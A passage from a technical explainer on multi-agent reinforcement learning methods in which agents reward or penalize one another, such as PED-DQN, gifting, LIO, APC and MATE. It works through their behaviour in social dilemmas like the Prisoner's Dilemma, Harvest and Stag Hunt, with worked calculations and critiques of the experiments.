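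In PED-DQN, agent 2's expectation is also an average over agent 1's moves, but it covers only agent 2's reward. Agent 1 still receives its own reward in full, including all the variation that agent 2 causes. When agent 1 cooperates, its reshaped reward is 3.11 or 0.10 depending on agent 2's move, a difference of about 3. Social welfare, the sum of the two agents' rewards, is 6 or 4, a difference of only 2. So in this game, the evaluations give agent 1 a noisier reward than social welfare would.

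The comparison can reverse in a large group. In the earlier Harvest example, a summed reward gave 7 to each of the five idle agents. If the seven pickers had expected their apples, their signals would be close to zero, so the idle agents would get almost nothing.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, measured how much the subtraction can matter. Each of 100 agents decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal was to minimize the set's average error. Agents that all received G had trouble learning. Agents that received the Aristocrat Utility did best, and also beat a simple search that kept any random change that helped. With 1,000 devices, their lead over the search grew to as much as a factor of twenty.

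That experiment is a favourable case because anyone who knows the devices' errors can calculate G for choices the agents didn't make. In Harvest, this would require a model of how apples grow and how the other agents would have reacted. A peer in PED-DQN only has to compare its own reward with what it expected. This method reduces noise less, but it doesn't require a model of the game.

### What signals near zero mean

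Hostallero and colleagues plotted the signals in one of their pursuit games and found that they tended towards zero during training. They reasonably took this as evidence that the method converges. They also concluded that the method ends up reshaping rewards only as much as needed to keep social welfare high, which doesn't follow.

An agent's average signal goes to zero when its expectations become accurate, regardless of how the signals affect incentives. In the trained Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 receives about 0.11 when it cooperates with a cooperating partner and −2.89 when it defects on one. If it cooperates 96.5% of the time, the average is 0.965 × 0.11 − 0.035 × 2.89, or about 0.005. But the penalty for defecting is still just as large. If the signals stopped and the agents kept learning, defecting would again earn 1 more than cooperating.

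Signals can also be near zero when agents don't cooperate at all. Two agents that always defect and have learned to expect a reward of 1 send each other signals of exactly zero. To find out whether the reshaping still works, one has to compare the reshaped rewards for actions that agents rarely take with those for their usual actions. Hostallero and colleagues did this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the comparison is easy because there are only four possible pairs of actions.

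### Games with many steps

In a longer game, agent 1's action can affect what agent 2 observes next, and therefore what agent 2 expects. The argument above relied on an expectation that agent 1 couldn't change, so it might seem to fail here. However, the expectations largely cancel over a whole episode. If agent 2's signals are z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, and its base rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, then

z₀ + γz₁ + γ²z₂ + … = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − Q(o₀, a₀)

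Each signal adds the discounted value of the next observation, and the following signal subtracts the same value. These terms cancel except for the first expectation, which agent 1 had no chance to influence. This derivation doesn't appear in the paper, but the same cancellation occurs in potential-based shaping, which, as Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues note, leaves the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent game unchanged. Agent 2's base reward is therefore the part of the signal that changes the game.

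Agent 2's expectations do affect *when* agent 1 is penalized for causing a loss. Suppose agent 2 is one step away from an apple worth 1, with γ = 0.9, and agent 1 gets there first. If agent 2 doesn't predict this, it sends 0 and then −1, which is −0.9 after discounting. If it predicts the loss as agent 1 approaches, it sends −0.9 immediately and 0 when agent 1 takes the apple. The discounted total is the same, but in the second case agent 1 receives the penalty as it approaches the apple.

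The cancellation is exact only if agent 2 follows its policy without exploring, its Mission DQN stays fixed during the episode, and agent 1 receives every signal. Agent 1 misses some signals when agents count as peers only while they are in view. Because agent 1 observes only part of the environment, it may also get very different signals for the same action in what looks to it like the same situation.

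With three or more agents, a peer's signal also reflects what the other agents did. If their actions don't depend on agent 1's, this only makes agent 1 slower to learn which action is better.

The thresholds for β also don't show that agents will learn to cooperate, and Hostallero and colleagues have no proof of convergence. The thresholds compare two actions at the same moment, whereas a learner compares estimates it formed at different times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 might have learned a value close to 4 for defecting while its partner still expected it to defect. Once the partner expects cooperation, cooperating earns only 3 and defecting earns 1. Agent 1 may then go back to defecting until it has received the 1 often enough to correct its old estimate. Wolpert and Tumer describe a related difficulty with the Aristocrat Utility, which depends on how often an agent makes each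 move and so changes as soon as the agent starts learning from it.

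## How well did PED-DQN work in experiments?

Hostallero and colleagues also tested PED-DQN in two games larger than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In resource sharing, agents pass gems around a ring, and in partially cooperative pursuit, predators hunt prey together while trying to save energy. The researchers published the results mostly as learning curves without final scores, so the rankings here are based on their descriptions.

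### What they compared it with

One baseline was independent DQN, in which each agent learns only from its base reward. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) note in *QMIX* that independent Q-learning often does surprisingly well in practice.

QMIX represented the opposite approach, in which all agents learn from one joint reward. Its central network combines their Q-values using weights that are never negative, so raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's value. If each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value, the resulting joint action has the highest estimated team value. However, QMIX can only approximate the team's value in tasks where an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step. Hostallero and colleagues gave it the global state during training, which in the pursuit game included every agent's coordinates. They also removed the layers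 that let agents remember earlier observations, because QMIX learned faster and performed better without them.

The other two comparisons were simplified versions of PED-DQN. PE-DQN is the one-network version described earlier. Prosocial DQN also has one network, but its agents send their peers the reward they just received instead of an evaluation. Each agent then learns from

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ + β · (average of its peers' base rewards)

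### Passing gems around a ring

Eight agents form a ring, and each starts with some gems and has a target number to reach. At every step, an agent chooses to open, close or share. An agent that shares gives one gem to each immediate neighbour that chose to open, and if it has too few gems for all of them, the game picks the receivers at random. The giver and receiver each lose 1 reward per gem transferred. Each agent also loses 1 for every gem it has above or below its target. The targets add up to the total number of gems, so the best possible reward on any step is zero.

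The task is hard because gems often have to pass through agents that don't need them. Suppose agent 1 has one gem too many, agent 2 has the right number, and agent 3 is one short. If nothing moves, agents 1 and 3 each lose 1 per step. Moving the gem to agent 3 takes two steps, and agent 2 loses 3 in total (1 for receiving the gem, 1 for holding a surplus, and 1 for passing it on). The group loses 6 over those two steps instead of 4, but then loses 2 less on every later step. Agent 2 gets none of that benefit, so an independent learner in its place does better by staying closed. Hostallero and colleagues likewise explain independent DQN's results by saying that an agent that has reached its target has no reason to let gems through.

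PED-DQN earned considerably more base reward than the other methods. PE-DQN and QMIX did about equally well but behaved differently. QMIX's agents got close to their targets but gave too little weight to the cost of moving gems. Part of QMIX's shortfall may come from the restriction on its network, because sharing is useful only if a neighbour opens at the same step. A run of independent DQN agents trained on the joint reward would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm, but the main text does not report one.

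Prosocial DQN improved for about the first quarter of training, then got worse. Hostallero and colleagues explain that sharing immediate rewards amplifies short-term losses of reward, whereas a peer evaluation also includes the rewards an agent expects later.

The three-agent example shows how this could happen. When agent 2 passes the gem on, agent 3 loses 1 but is no longer short. Its reward on that step is −1, the same as without the gem, so a prosocial agent 3 sends the same number either way and agent 2 gets no immediate credit for its help. The benefit comes later, when agent 3 starts sending 0 instead of −1, and agent 2 has to connect this with its earlier action. That is hard because agents can see their neighbours' previous actions but not their gem counts.

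With PED-DQN, agent 3 reports the benefit immediately. If γ is 0.9 and the game is long, being one gem short forever is worth −10. If agent 3 didn't expect the gem, it sends a peer evaluation of −1 + 0 − (−10) = 9.

Over a whole episode, though, a peer's evaluations add up to its base rewards minus a constant, so both schemes give agent 2 roughly the same total incentive to help. Evaluations have the advantage here because they arrive early enough for agent 2 to learn from them.

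### Hunting at the cost of energy

In partially cooperative pursuit, predators move on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, and each sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it. The prey don't learn and move to empty neighbouring cells. Capturing a prey requires at least three predators around it. Each predator starts with 100 units of energy and spends 1 on every action except staying still.

Predators receive a reward only at the end of the episode. Part of it depends on how many prey the group caught and is the same for every predator, and the rest depends on the predator's own remaining energy. A predator that saves energy while others hunt therefore still gets the full shared part.

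Hostallero and colleagues varied the two parts to create three versions of the game. In the middle-ground design, the best policy is to catch prey while keeping some energy. In the extremes design, agents should commit either to hunting or to saving energy, and hunting brings a higher reward. In the trust design, hunting also brings the highest reward, but agents that start to hunt are worse off until they become good at it. For example, a predator might get 100 for saving all its energy, 60 if the group hunts half-heartedly, and 250 if the group hunts well. (These numbers are invented, because the paper gives the reward functions only as curves.)

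| Design | PED-DQN | QMIX | Independent DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-ground | earned a relatively good reward | hunted too much | saved energy and still did well |
| Extremes | hunted | hunted | saved energy |
| Trust | hunted | balanced hunting and saving | saved energy |

Independent DQN did surprisingly well in the middle-ground design because its agents, though they had learned to save energy, could still catch prey that happened to come close. Selfish behaviour was nearly good enough there, so this version is a weak test of cooperation. Hostallero and colleagues don't claim that PED-DQN performed best in it.

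The methods differed more clearly in the extremes design. Saving energy only requires an agent to stand still, while hunting requires several agents to coordinate. Independent DQN agents learned to save energy, even though hunting gives a higher reward. PE-DQN agents did the same, possibly because of the feedback between evaluations described earlier.

Prosocial DQN learned to hunt, but more slowly than PED-DQN and QMIX. Its agents received rewards only at the last step, so they had nothing to send before then. A PED-DQN agent can send a positive signal as soon as a capture raises the reward it expects at the end. The late reward also led the prosocial agents to gather near the end of the episode, which helped them catch prey that came within reach.

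Hostallero and colleagues suggest that, in the trust design, the dip discouraged QMIX's agents from exploring risky hunts, while positive evaluations encouraged PED-DQN's agents to keep hunting. This is plausible, but the evaluations don't remove the dip. If everyone hunts badly, everyone's final reward is low, and the evaluations over the episode reflect that. Any advantage would again have to come from timing, since a capture produces positive signals immediately, before the final reward accounts for the energy the agents used. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

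The paper plots results for the simplified versions in two games, and each version did badly in one of them. PE-DQN cooperated to some extent in resource sharing but not in the extremes design, and prosocial DQN did the reverse. This is the best evidence that PED-DQN needs both the evaluations and the second network.

The published formula for PE-DQN's signal swaps the current and next observations. Suppose an agent moves from a situation worth 1 to one worth 2 and receives no reward. With γ = 0.9, its signal should be 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, but the published formula gives 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, a penalty for an improvement. This is probably a misprint, since PE-DQN did help in resource sharing. If the code contains the same error, the comparison with PE-DQN doesn't test the value of a second network.

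### Changing the weight and the peers

Hostallero and colleagues also trained PED-DQN in resource sharing with seven values of the weight β, from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. Weights below 1 gave lower base rewards, and weights above 1 brought no significant improvement.

The three-agent example suggests why the gains might level off. Agent 2 loses 3 by passing the gem along. If T steps remain after the transfer, agent 1 gains T + 1 and agent 3 gains T, so the average gain of agent 2's two peers is T + ½. Ignoring discounting, helping raises agent 2's total reshaped reward when

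β > 3 / (T + ½)

With β = 0.25, agent 2 benefits from helping only if at least twelve steps remain. Three steps are enough with β = 1, and two with β = 1.5, so most of the improvement comes before β reaches 1. Matching the group's total reward exactly would require β = 2, one unit for each neighbour, which is higher than any value tested. The researchers report no similar test for the pursuit game, where the best weight could be quite different.

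The test of peer sets described earlier also used resource sharing. Agents did best when their peers were both immediate neighbours. The researchers argue that when the left neighbour is the only peer, its single evaluation provides too little information.

Widening the set of peers to include agents two places away also changed the weights. An agent weights each peer's signal by β/2 when it has two peers and by β/4 when it has four. For the immediate neighbours, this is the same as halving β, which the other test had already shown to be harmful. Doubling β for the wider set would have shown whether the extra peers themselves did any harm.

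### How strong the evidence is

The averages come from only five or six training runs with different random seeds and are shown with 95% confidence intervals. With five runs, such an interval normally extends about 1.2 standard deviations on either side of the average. Small differences between the curves therefore aren't convincing, though a gap as large as PED-DQN's lead in resource sharing can be.

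Apart from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers tested PED-DQN in only two environments, both of which they built or adapted for this study. They didn't test it in Harvest or Coin, and they didn't compare it with the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, though they discuss that method. They also have no proof that PED-DQN converges, and signals near zero don't prove that it does.

The experiments also don't test agents with different priorities, although handling such agents is one of the main reasons for the method. In the pursuit game all predators have the same reward function, and in resource sharing the agents differ only in their targets and starting gems. None of the tests includes agents whose rewards measure different things on different scales, such as delivery time and battery use. With such agents, averaging evaluations could cause the same problem as adding rewards,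 since an agent with larger rewards would also send larger evaluations.

Every agent in these experiments sent truthful signals and learned from its reshaped reward, so the experiments didn't test a single selfish agent among cooperative ones. The runs with β = 0 didn't test this either, because all agents ignored their peers. A lone selfish agent is in a much better position than the agents in those runs, since it can benefit from the others' restraint.

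No one seems to have published an independent reproduction of the 2020 results. The closest is a comparison by Raissouni and colleagues, who used PED-DQN as a baseline for their reputation method in a similar hunting game. In a 12 × 12 grid with 23 hunters, PED-DQN caught 90 prey at its peak, and independent learners caught 64 at theirs. This supports the claim that peer evaluations help in hunting games with more agents, but it is only one pair of peak values, from a different environment and a study testing a rival method.

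Later work on peer incentives has mostly built on other methods. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), one reviewer called PED-DQN perhaps the most relevant work the submission had failed to cite, but considered it too recent to require as a baseline. Six years later, Altmann and colleagues review several kinds of peer incentives as related work without naming PED-DQN. Its performance against better-known methods therefore remains largely unknown.

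## Can agents learn what to reward in one another?

In PED-DQN, a formula computes the signals each agent sends from its rewards and expectations. An agent could instead choose when to reward a peer, and learn from experience whether doing so brings it more reward. This is hard to learn because sending a reward may immediately reduce the sender's own reward, but benefits the sender only once the recipient has changed its behaviour, which can take many episodes.

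### Giving as an action

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave each agent an extra action that sends a reward to the agents in front of it. They compared three rules for where this reward comes from. With zero-sum gifting, the giver loses exactly what the others receive. With a fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with 40 units that it can give away but not keep, so giving doesn't reduce its own reward. With a replenishable budget, an agent starts with an empty budget and adds one unit to it for every two apples it picks. Both kinds of budget add new reward to the game, while zero-sum gifts only transfer existing reward between agents.

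The test used a ten-agent version of Harvest, with a separate DQN for each agent. A gift was worth 1 in total, and its beam had the same range as the beam that removes other agents from the game. Without gifts, the harvest collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 and then recovered, much as Perolat and colleagues had found. The same happened with both kinds of gift budget. With zero-sum gifts, the harvest dipped only slightly and reached its final level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than in the other conditions.

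The main reason was probably that zero-sum agents learned to aim early, not that they were generous. Agents act at random early in training, so they often gave by accident, and each gift reduced the giver's reward by 1 if anyone was in range. Removing the neighbours avoided that loss, so zero-sum agents already knew how to aim when overharvesting began.

Lupu and Precup also switched off both beams in agents saved partway through training. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, agents from the zero-sum runs harvested more sustainably than the rest, though they became greedy later. Lupu and Precup think gifts had encouraged the earlier restraint. However, they didn't test a beam that reduced its user's reward by 1 and gave nobody anything, so the effect of receiving gifts can't be separated from the effect of losing reward by giving them.

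Under all three rules, agents eventually stopped giving, except for some that used the action to wait when their budget was empty. An agent does better by accepting gifts and making none, and these agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't withhold gifts from those that never gave. Giving also used up a turn. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) instead makes the gift a separate yes-or-no decision alongside the agent's ordinary action.

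### Gifts in a game with a risky equilibrium

In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but trying to reach it is risky. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) used versions in which two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10. At −6, hunting earns more reward on average only if the partner hunts more than seven-eighths of the time, so learners that start at random usually end up foraging. The researchers added zero-sum gifts of 10 and trained pairs of DQN agents 1,024 times for each version.

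| Reward for hunting alone | Runs that ended in mutual hunting, without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

Gifts helped less in larger groups. With four players and a reward of −6 for hunting alone, the share rose from 5.1% to 7.4%.

Wang and colleagues explain that early gifts reduce the risk of hunting. A lone hunter who receives 10 ends up with 4 instead of −6. But both agents choose at the same time, so the gift can't depend on what its recipient does. A forager would receive the same 10 and end up with 11, so foraging would still be better than hunting alone by 7.

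The payoff an agent loses by giving may explain more. The researchers also analysed a simplified learner that has a numerical preference for each of four actions. At each step, the preference for an action changes by that action's probability times the difference between the action's average payoff and the learner's overall average payoff. Suppose a lone hunter gets −6 and the partner hunts 60% of the time. Gifts received add the same amount to every row below, so they cancel out of the difference.

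| Action | Probability | Average payoff | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, no gift | 0.4 | −1.2 | +1.25 |
| Forage, no gift | 0.2 | 1.0 | +1.06 |
| Hunt and give | 0.2 | −11.2 | −1.38 |
| Forage and give | 0.2 | −9.0 | −0.94 |

Gifts reduce the giver's reward and bring the overall average down to −4.32, so hunting and foraging without a gift both look better than average. Learning reinforces hunting more because the agent hunts more often, even though foraging yields 2.2 more reward. Without the option to give, an agent that hunts 60% of the time would shift towards foraging.

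The same effect would strengthen foraging in an agent that happened to forage more. Since most runs end in foraging anyway, amplifying early habits mostly helps hunting. This fits the experiments, where about a fifth of the runs with gifts ended in hunting at every level of risk, and gifts did slight harm in the safest version. But DQN agents learn differently from the simplified learner, so this is at most part of the explanation.

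In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, zero-sum gifts can't make cooperation stable. A gift lowers its giver's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, so keeping the reward is always better. Wang and colleagues prove that zero-sum gifting adds no new pure-strategy equilibria, so the only one is still for both players to defect and give nothing. A gift can make cooperation the better choice in a social dilemma only if it depends on the recipient's action. If the game repeats, players can base their gifts on what the partner did in the last round, and new equilibria may appear.

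### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) designed an agent that learns this dependence. Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent an ordinary policy and a separate *incentive function*. The function is a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a reward for each of them. If gᵢⱼ is what agent i gives agent j, then agent j learns from

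r̂ⱼ = rⱼ + Σ gᵢⱼ, summed over all other agents i

In the experiments, every incentive lay between 0 and a maximum of 2 or 3, so agents could reward but not penalize one another.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive base rewards and incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy once, making actions more likely if high reshaped rewards followed them.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
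4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own *base* reward in the new episode, minus a cost for the incentives it gave in the first one.

The last step is unusual because an agent's incentives don't appear anywhere in its own base reward. They affect it only by changing what the other agents learned in step 2. Write ηᵢ for the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θ′ⱼ for agent j's policy parameters after the update, and Jᵢ for agent i's discounted base reward in the new episode. By the chain rule,

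∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σ (∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) · (∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ), summed over the recipients j

The factor ∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ measures how a slightly different incentive would have changed the recipient's learning step. The giver can calculate it because it knows the recipient's update formula, which includes the incentives. The factor ∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ measures how the recipient's new policy affects the giver, and the giver estimates this effect from the new episode. An agent with an ordinary gift action would have to discover the combined effect by trial and error. Its learning algorithm credits actions with what happens later in the same episode, but the effect of a gift mostly appears in later episodes.

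The cost is the discounted total of the incentives the agent gave, multiplied by a coefficient. It counts only when the agent trains its incentive function. It isn't subtracted from the agent's base reward or from the reward that trains its policy. Yang and colleagues argue that the cost shouldn't be included in the policy's reward because the policy doesn't choose the incentives.

### One update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

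This example uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as before (3, 0, 4 and 1). Agent 2 cooperates half the time. Agent 1 starts by giving Agent 2 a reward of 1 whether it cooperates or defects, and giving this reward doesn't reduce Agent 1's own payoff.

Defecting earns agent 2 one more than cooperating, and the two incentives cancel. With a learning rate of 0.1, its probability of cooperating falls from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 1 − 1) = 0.4.

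Agent 1 now adjusts its incentives. Its base reward is 3 higher when agent 2 cooperates, whatever agent 1 does. One more unit of reward for cooperating would have raised agent 2's probability of cooperating by 0.1, and so agent 1's expected base reward by 0.3. One more unit for defecting would have lowered agent 1's expected base reward by the same amount. If agent 1's incentive function has a learning rate of 1, it next gives agent 2 a reward of 1.3 for cooperating and 0.7 for defecting.

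The difference of 0.6 is still too small to offset the gain from defecting, so agent 2's probability of cooperating falls again, to 0.36. Agent 1 then increases the difference to 1.2, and in the third round agent 2's probability rises for the first time, to 0.38. If agent 2 has an incentive function too, it does the same to agent 1. With a similar calculation, Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation.

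The proof leaves out the penalty agent 1 incurs for giving rewards, which can change the outcome. In this example, agent 1 incurs the penalty only when agent 2 cooperates. If the penalty coefficient is 1 and agent 2 cooperates half the time, raising the reward by one unit adds 0.5 to the expected penalty, more than the benefit of 0.3. Agent 1 would reduce the reward whenever agent 2 cooperated more than 30% of the time, so full cooperation couldn't last, even though cooperation is worth 3 to agent 1 and requires a reward of only slightly more than 1. This happens because the update counts the full penalty but only the benefit from a single learning step.

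The coefficient therefore has to be small when recipients learn slowly. Yang and colleagues found that results were sensitive to it, and that a large value drives incentives to zero before agents can learn their effect. They set it to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 0.0001 in their largest game, so giving incentives carried little or no penalty.

### What LIO achieved

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2, the best possible. When they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that gave no incentives, the joint reward was close to −3. The LIO agent had learned to defect while rewarding its partner for cooperating. Not counting those incentives, the partner did worse than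 it would have under mutual defection.

Escape Room is a small game designed so that agents need to reward one another. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough others pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 for doing so. The best total is 9 with two agents and one lever-puller, and 8 with three agents and two lever-pullers. LIO agents came close to both values. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total, and learners with gift actions solved the game in only some runs.

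In another version of the game, only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. A LIO agent at the door and an ordinary learner at the lever reached a total reward near 9. The lever-puller's average reward, including incentives, stayed below zero, even though it could have received zero by standing still. Once it was regularly pulling the lever and exploring less, the LIO agent no longer had to make up for all the reward it lost by pulling.

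The largest test was Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. Two agents played 50-step episodes on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 cells and could see the whole map. Yang and colleagues give the scores only as curves over five runs. LIO agents collected clearly more apples than ordinary learners and inequity-averse agents, and came close to a central learner trained on the joint reward. One LIO agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

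The incentive function was accurate only for behaviour that still occurred during training. The researchers tested a harvester's function on scripted partners. Up to about episode 35,000, it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000 it also rewarded misses, probably because the harvester's real partner had stopped missing.

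### How LIO differs from PED-DQN

A PED-DQN signal reflects how an event affected its sender, whereas LIO trains agents to give whatever incentives increase their own base reward, regardless of the recipient's welfare. Suppose agent B can take five apples from agent C, and doing so brings agent A one apple. C's loss produces a negative signal to B under PED-DQN, but LIO gives A a reason to reward B for taking the apples. Since C can't impose a penalty in LIO, it has to offer B a larger reward for leaving them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others is an open question.

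The methods also differ in whether sending an incentive lowers the reward the sender learns from. The incentive is *costly* if it does and *free* if it doesn't.

| Method | Cost to the sender | Total reward the agents learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum gifting | The full value of the gift | Stays the same |
| Gifting from a budget | Nothing, until the budget runs out | Rises |
| PED-DQN | Nothing | Rises or falls |
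| LIO | Counts only in training the incentive function | Rises |

Selfish agents have a reason to stop sending incentives that reduce their own reward, and in Harvest they did stop. Incentives that don't reduce the sender's reward avoid this problem, but then the sender has no reason to limit them. They also change the game more. For this reason, *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes LIO for creating rewards instead of taking them from the giver.

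LIO also requires far more information than PED-DQN, whose agents compute their signals without any information about the recipient. A basic LIO agent needs every other agent's action, policy parameters and learning rule. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version that estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. It solved Escape Room more slowly, and it still needs each recipient's observations, base rewards and learning rule. The researchers argue that rational incentives require this information anyway.

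This is a serious limitation if agents have different owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that interventions that depend on every agent using the same learning algorithm are unlikely to help in that setting. The warning also covers methods that modify agents' objectives, so it applies to PED-DQN too.

### Incentives without the recipient's parameters

Some later researchers don't let the agents decide what to reward. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranks recorded episodes by how well the group withstood disruptions and infers a reward function from the ranking. Altmann and colleagues have agents exchange rewards directly. Two other methods let each agent judge its peers but replace LIO's gradient with simpler rules.

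In LASE, a method from Kong and colleagues, each agent gives away a share of its own reward. The method estimates how much better off the agent is than it would have been, on average, if a particular peer had acted differently. PED-DQN's signal lacks this counterfactual comparison. The agent predicts the peer's usual behaviour from the actions it has seen, so it doesn't need access to the peer's parameters, but it must know what every agent did on that step.

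LASE replaces negative shares with zero, which limits how much cooperation it can sustain. In a two-player game, the share of its reward that an agent gives a peer for cooperating equals the agent's estimate of the probability that the peer would defect. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 again, cooperating and defecting earn the same when each agent expects the other to cooperate 75% of the time. If both cooperate, they swap a quarter of their rewards and end up with 3 each. A player that defects on a cooperator gives away a quarter of its 4 and receives nothing, so it also ends up with 3. Against a defector, both actions bring 1. Above 75%, the gifts are too small and defecting earns more, as it does without gifts.

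PED-DQN avoids this limit because the penalty for defecting grows as the bonus for cooperating shrinks. The calculation leaves out future rounds, but its result matches the analysis by Kong and colleagues, in which agents always cooperated in Stag Hunt but settled on a probability of cooperating above one half in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties instead. In its method, APC, each agent trains a network to predict which of a peer's actions would hurt the agent most, using only the agent's own observations and rewards and the other agents' actions. If the peer takes an action that the network rates as more harmful than average, the peer loses an amount of reward that depends on the rating, and the punisher loses some reward too. In the experiments with spatial games, the two losses were equal.

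LIO calculates how an incentive will change a recipient, while an APC agent counts how often punishment has worked. It divides time into windows and checks in each one whether the peer defected less often than before. If punishment failed in three of the last ten windows, the agent punishes the next defection with a probability of 0.7. It therefore wastes fewer fees on peers that don't respond.

Tang and colleagues tested APC in four games. The table gives the groups' total base reward, averaged over five runs.

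| Version | Coin | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Untrained harm predictor | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| Always punishes defections | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

The learned judgement of harm clearly matters. Adjusting the probability made almost no difference here, because peers that learn to avoid punishment soon do little that warrants it.

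However, a rule determines when APC agents punish, so they don't decide for themselves whether punishing is worth the fee. In a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3, withholding a contribution gains a player 0.4, so four punishers need to take only slightly more than 0.1 each to deter it. But any one of them could save its own fees by leaving the punishing to the other three, who could still deter defectors if each penalty were somewhat larger. Tang and colleagues' proof of cooperation assumes that everyone punishes. In their Coin experiments, ordinary learners that could choose whether to punish didn't learn to do it effectively, and kept taking each other's coins. Tang and colleagues compared APC with seven other methods, but not with LIO or PED-DQN.

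## Can a fixed exchange rule replace learned incentives?

A LIO agent has to learn how to influence its peers while it is still learning the game. A simpler option is to give every agent the same fixed exchange rule to apply to its own rewards, so that no agent has to train an incentive function. Phan, Sommer and colleagues proposed such a rule, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (2022) and extended it in a 2024 journal article, *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

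### Requests and responses in MATE

After each step, an agent checks the temporal-difference error for its base reward r:

r + γ · V(o′) − V(o)

V(o) is the discounted total reward the agent expects after seeing observation o. If the error is zero or more, the agent sends all its neighbours a *request*, a token with a fixed positive value x that each neighbour receives as a reward.

Each neighbour then adds x to its own base reward and makes the same check. If the sum is at least as good as it expected, it answers with +x. Otherwise it answers with −x. Every agent learns from

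r̂ᵢ = rᵢ + (largest request received) + (smallest response received)

and a term counts as zero if no such token arrived. The reshaped reward therefore always lies between r − x and r + 2x, however many neighbours there are.

Taking the smallest response lets a single objection trigger the full penalty. In PED-DQN, an agent with eleven peers is penalized by only an eleventh of one victim's loss. Phan and colleagues chose the minimum so that the other agents' responses can't outweigh one neighbour's objection. This choice also makes the penalty noisier, because a neighbour may object for reasons unrelated to the sender. If each of eleven neighbours independently had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, 69% of the sender's requests would meet at least one objection.

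MATE agents also reveal less than PED-DQN agents, because a token shows that its sender did at least as well as expected but not by how much.

### How large the token has to be

A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the reward for defecting on a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the reward for mutual defection, and S (sucker) is the reward for cooperating with a defector. The MATE experiments used T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3.

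Suppose two agents still choose at random, so each has an expected reward of −1.5 per step, and the token is worth 1. As before, the expected future return is the same after every step.

- If both cooperate, each gets −1, which is better than expected. Both send tokens and both accept, so each learns from −1 + 1 + 1 = 1.
- If only agent 1 defects, it gets 0 and sends a token. Agent 2 has −3, and the token lifts this only to −2, so agent 2 objects. Agent 1 learns from 0 − 1 = −1 and agent 2 from −2.
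- If both defect, each gets −2, which is worse than expected, and neither sends anything.

In letters, agent 1's reshaped reward is:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | R + 2x | S + x |
| **Agent 1 defects** | T − x | P |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when R + 2x ≥ T − x, which means x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector it requires S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. Both hold when

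x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

which is the condition that Altmann and colleagues give in their 2026 paper. On these payoffs, P − S is 1 and (T − R)/3 is ⅓, so x must be at least 1. At exactly 1, cooperating with a defector only ties with defecting. With a token between ⅓ and 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, as in Stag Hunt.

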